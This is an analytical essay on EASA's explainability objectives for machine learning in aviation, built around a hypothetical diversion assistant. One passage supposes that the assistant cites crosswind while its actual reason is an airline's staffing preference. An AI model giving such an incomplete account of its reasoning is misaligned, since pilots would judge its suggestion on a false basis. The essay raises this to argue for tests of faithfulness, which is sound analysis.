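Development and post-operational explainability is for the engineers who build and maintain a system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine an accident. They need detailed insight into the model, for example to find the conditions in which it performs badly. Operational explainability is for the pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers who use the system at work. They need to anticipate what it will do and judge whether a result makes sense. EASA notes that details of a model's inner workings could be very useful to a developer but meaningless to a pilot.

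The Concept Paper also separates explanations of the model, which it calls global, from explanations of one output, which it calls local or post hoc. This division only partly matches the division by audience. Explanations of the model are mainly for engineers and certifiers, but everyone may need an explanation of an output. A pilot wants to know why the assistant is proposing a certain airport. An investigator may ask the same question about the same output six months later, and will want every input behind it. An applicant therefore can't satisfy both audiences by choosing one global method and one local method.

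### What engineers, certifiers and investigators should get

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes each group's needs. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help find remaining bias and help show that the model does nothing unintended.

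Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document methods that meet these needs. EASA takes its examples from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean. Daedalean was developing a system that detects other aircraft with a neural network. To explain a model, an applicant might visualise its filters or find the inputs that most strongly activate part of it. To explain an output, the applicant might use a local approximation, as LIME does, or a saliency map. The methods for explaining a model examine the inside of the network, but they don't include the interventions that mechanistic interpretability requires.

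Under EXP-04, the system must be able to indicate its level of confidence in an output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. Under EXP-05, it must monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers have established the model's performance. For a camera that looks for other aircraft, the domain might be daylight with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The system must monitor the distribution of inputs as well as their range. If it was trained mostly on clear days and then flies in haze for a month, the mix of conditions has changed even if visibility never drops below 5 kilometres. Under EXP-06 and EXP-07, it must also monitor its outputs and confidence level. Under EXP-08, the applicant ensures that the recorded data include the results of all this monitoring.

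A confidence figure can be the most useful thing a pilot sees, even though it gives no reason for an output and may seem an odd kind of explanation. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did about as well as people who also saw reasons.

### Recording what happened

Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. EASA describes three uses for this data. Airlines use it to check day to day whether crews are using the system safely. The applicant uses it to look for gradual changes, such as inputs drifting away from the conditions assumed in development. Official investigators use it to reconstruct an accident or serious incident to prevent another one, not to assign blame.

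Only the third use calls for a recorder that can survive a crash. It must hold its data for long periods without electrical power, and investigators need a way to locate it and tools to read damaged memory. The recording starts automatically, before or when the system begins to operate, and continues until the system stops.

The data should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and identify unexpected behaviour. They should also show when communication or cooperation between the system and the crew broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of what the crew did at their controls, since a log of the system's messages can't show whether anyone read them.

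Because the model is frozen at approval, investigators could rerun it on the recorded inputs if the applicant keeps the exact version that flew. They could then change one input at a time to see which changes would have altered the output. EASA does not spell out this step, but without it the record shows only what the model received and produced, not why it produced that output.

### A diversion assistant in the cockpit

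The remaining objectives concern end users. Under EXP-10, the applicant must identify what needs explaining for each output relevant to the user's task. EXP-11 to EXP-17 set the qualities of the explanation, and EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover warnings. EASA mentions an assistant that suggests where to divert as an example of Level 1B but doesn't develop it.

Developers are already building systems of this kind. At an EASA conference in September 2026, the agency presented ten finalists from 50 entries to an AI competition (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). One finalist, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty while they make a decision. The company says the software is meant to make its reasoning traceable and that the pilot still makes the decisions.

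In a hypothetical case, a thunderstorm closes an airliner's destination airport when the aircraft has 3,000 kilograms of fuel left. It burns 40 kilograms a minute and must land with at least 1,200. It could reach Easby airport in 20 minutes with 2,200 kilograms left, or Norvik in 35 minutes with 1,600. The crosswind is 38 knots at Easby, above the aircraft's limit of 35, and 12 knots at Norvik. The assistant, a neural network trained on past diversions, displays "Norvik, 35 min, 1,600 kg at landing. Easby nearer, but crosswind 38 kt, limit 35."

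The table follows the pilot through the diversion. The checks are suggestions and the numbers in them are invented.

| When | What the pilot sees | Objectives | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | What the assistant aims for, what data it learned from and which conditions it doesn't cover | EXP-12, 15, 18 | In a simulator, pilots take the right steps when the assistant reports that it is outside its limits |
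| Before the decision | The suggestion and the main reason | EXP-11, 12, 13 | Pilots can say why the assistant passed over Easby, and they reject bad suggestions more often than pilots who see only a name |
| Before the decision | "Confidence 90%", and the source and age of the weather report | EXP-04, 12 | Experienced captains accept about 90 percent of the suggestions that carry this figure |
| Before the decision, on request | Fuel, wind and runway length for five airports | EXP-14, 16 | Pilots find a given figure within ten seconds without missing a radio call |
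| On the way to Norvik | A warning if the wind there changes or the inputs leave the operating limits | EXP-05, 19 | Testers feed in new weather and sensor faults, and time the warning |
| After landing | The suggestion again, with the data behind it | EXP-09, 16 | Someone who was not on board reconstructs the events from the recording |

*Clarity and relevance.* Under EXP-11, explanations should be presented clearly and unambiguously. An explanation is relevant under EXP-12 if the pilot can use it to judge whether the suggestion is appropriate. EASA's list of possible contents includes the system's goal, the conditions it trained on, the weight it gave each factor, the sources of its data and any trade-offs. Trade-offs are important here because the assistant might suggest Norvik partly because the airline has staff and cheaper handling there. A pilot who reads only about the wind then couldn't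 judge how much the suggestion improves safety. EASA writes only that strategies for such trade-offs "could be part of the explanation when needed".

*Level of detail.* Under EXP-13 the applicant matches the level of detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. EXP-14 lets users adjust it where the system allows this. Experts may need less detail than novices, and a long explanation is useless to someone with no time to read it. Trust is a more doubtful basis for setting the detail. EASA reasons that a pilot who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, but that pilot is also the most likely to follow a bad suggestion. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the supposed AI was wrong. It would be safer to set the detail by how much harm a mistake could do.

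Under EXP-15 the applicant decides when the explanation appears, and under EXP-16 the user can ask for more. EASA includes training in the timing of explanations. Pilots who have learned how the assistant works can interpret its suggestions for themselves, which EASA calls latent explainability. In the air, the pilot needs the information before any step that affects the flight. In an emergency, though, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so with smoke in the cabin the display might show only "Easby, 20 min".

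The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is stricter about the same problem in medical software. If clinicians have no time to check a recommendation, it regulates the software as a device. EASA allows a shorter or later explanation, which is reasonable only if tests before approval have shown that crews can rely on the suggestion alone.

EXP-18 requires training and instructions on what to do when the system reports low confidence or leaves its operating limits. EXP-19 requires that users be warned of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. Both objectives depend on the monitoring described for engineers. These warnings should lower the pilot's trust, and EASA acknowledges that an explanation that reports a malfunction will not increase it.

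### An objective without a test

Under objective EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA lists five attributes that should make it possible to assess explainability: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It suggests means of compliance for the first four, which are ways for an applicant to show that it has met an objective. It does not suggest any for validity or define the term.

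The message about Easby, like the navigation app's, could be accurate about the wind without giving the network's actual reason for preferring Norvik. Comparing the message with measurements at the airport would reveal an outdated weather report, but it wouldn't show whether the wind was the reason.

The applicant could test faithfulness by adapting the navigation app's test, lowering Easby's crosswind to 20 knots in the recorded data and running the model again. If the model then suggests Easby, the wind was decisive. If it still suggests Norvik, something else was enough to produce the suggestion. For example, the network may have learned from past diversions that crews tend to choose airports where their airline has staff. The message about the wind would still be true and would convince most pilots, but it would leave out a reason that could matter when the wind is lighter.

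Several other objectives, including EXP-10 and EXP-18, also lack a means of compliance, but the gap in EXP-17 is the most serious. An applicant could produce a clear, brief and well-timed message, show that pilots find it useful, and still give them the wrong reason. The objectives cover who needs an explanation, what it should contain, when it should appear and in what form, but they leave the applicant and the authority to decide what standard it must meet.

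Under objective EXP-03, the applicant is to identify and document explainability methods that satisfy the stated needs, but the objective includes no test for whether a method faithfully reflects how the model works. EASA calls the methods it lists illustrative because they apply mainly to networks that process images. The diversion assistant works instead with figures on wind, fuel and runways. The listed methods include saliency maps, some of which hardly change when a network's weights are randomized.

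### Assurance before explanation

EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability, which it calls "impractical" otherwise. Learning assurance is the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and under all foreseeable conditions. EASA does not expect explanations to make up for a poorly tested model. In medicine, researchers argue over whether explanation or validation matters more, whereas EASA requires both and puts validation first.

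Aviation needs a new kind of assurance for neural networks because its usual method doesn't work for them. Under DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and back again. The main difficulty, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, is that engineers can't trace requirements to a network's weights in this way, because the weights come from training. The paper also objects that networks don't behave deterministically, but this is less convincing for frozen models, which normally give the same output for the same input.

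EASA wants assurance before explanation, but it also expects explanations to reveal bias and unintended behaviour, which is part of the assurance. In practice, a team would have to alternate between the two, as the researchers who studied COVID-19 X-rays did with heat maps and experiments.

EASA also accepts that applicants may not always be able to explain an AI system well enough. They then have to address the remaining risk under a separate part of the framework, called safety risk mitigation. For the diversion assistant, this could mean adding a conventional program that blocks any airport beyond the aircraft's fuel range or wind limit, which would protect the pilot from the worst suggestions even if nobody could explain them.

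The scheme's most important limit is that it does not yet cover machine learning in the most safety-critical equipment. Aviation grades equipment by the harm a failure could cause, and for aircraft the highest grade, A, is for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will at first refuse components that use supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) at grades A and B, and will accept unsupervised learning only at grade D. It says this is because there is little operating experience and some means of compliance for the highest grades don't exist yet. This is prudent, but it means nobody has yet had to show that the explainability objectives are strong enough for the functions on which lives most directly depend.

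### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They set general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal is to apply these standards to each area of aviation. The regulations listed in EASA's terms of reference for this work include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.

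The main change for explainability is that it moves from an exploratory paper into proposed regulatory material. The substance appears largely unchanged. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable", which matches the Concept Paper's two audiences. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that operational explainability helps users understand a system's limits and intervene safely. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, much as under EXP-05 to EXP-09. The proposal also keeps the limit on critical functions and the ban on learning during operation.

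Waller's slide in the November 2025 presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows EASA moving the topic of people's interaction with AI from the ethics assessment objectives to the explainability group.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and to Level 3 systems. EASA accepted comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the division between development and operational explainability remains. EASA has also added a Level 0 for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

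EASA's summaries of the two documents don't list changes to individual EXP objectives, but the wider scope affects how those objectives would apply. At Level 3A, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so the explanation has to inform someone who may not have been following the flight. At Level 3B, there is no one to receive the explanations that the end-user objectives call for. The blog post describes a proposed substitute, an independent system that imitates a watchful human.

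The same post describes a second change that could weaken the demand for explanation. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 2 ties the depth of the development objectives mainly to how critical a system is, so a system that improves safety might need less evidence about how it works internally. Requiring less evidence is defensible if the safety benefit is well measured, but a model that relies on a shortcut can also look safe until conditions change.

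### What pilots and companies said

The sharpest public reactions came from pilots. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that black boxes, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable on board aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance. The association wants systems to be interpretable and traceable throughout their life. This is stricter than EASA's position, which can allow a partly opaque model if the applicant controls the remaining risk. Taken literally, the association's position could rule out the diversion assistant's neural network, however good the assistant's messages were, and favour a model that engineers can read.

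The association also warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, a position that conflicts with Level 2. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that the association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA published a joint position paper on keeping human control. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they also bear the consequences if an AI system makes a bad suggestion.

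The training company CAE described the proposal more favourably, as a set of high-level requirements that don't depend on a particular technology. Andrew Mitchell of the pilot school FTE Jerez advised schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now. He said EASA doesn't expect to approve systems at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they have handled alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations. These questions would suit the diversion assistant, because a crew that needs it is already in an abnormal situation.

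Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal. Some of the missing tests may come from industry, since EASA plans to complete its means of compliance partly with industrial standards. In June 2026, the standards body EUROCAE was still developing one of these, ED-324, with a target date of December.
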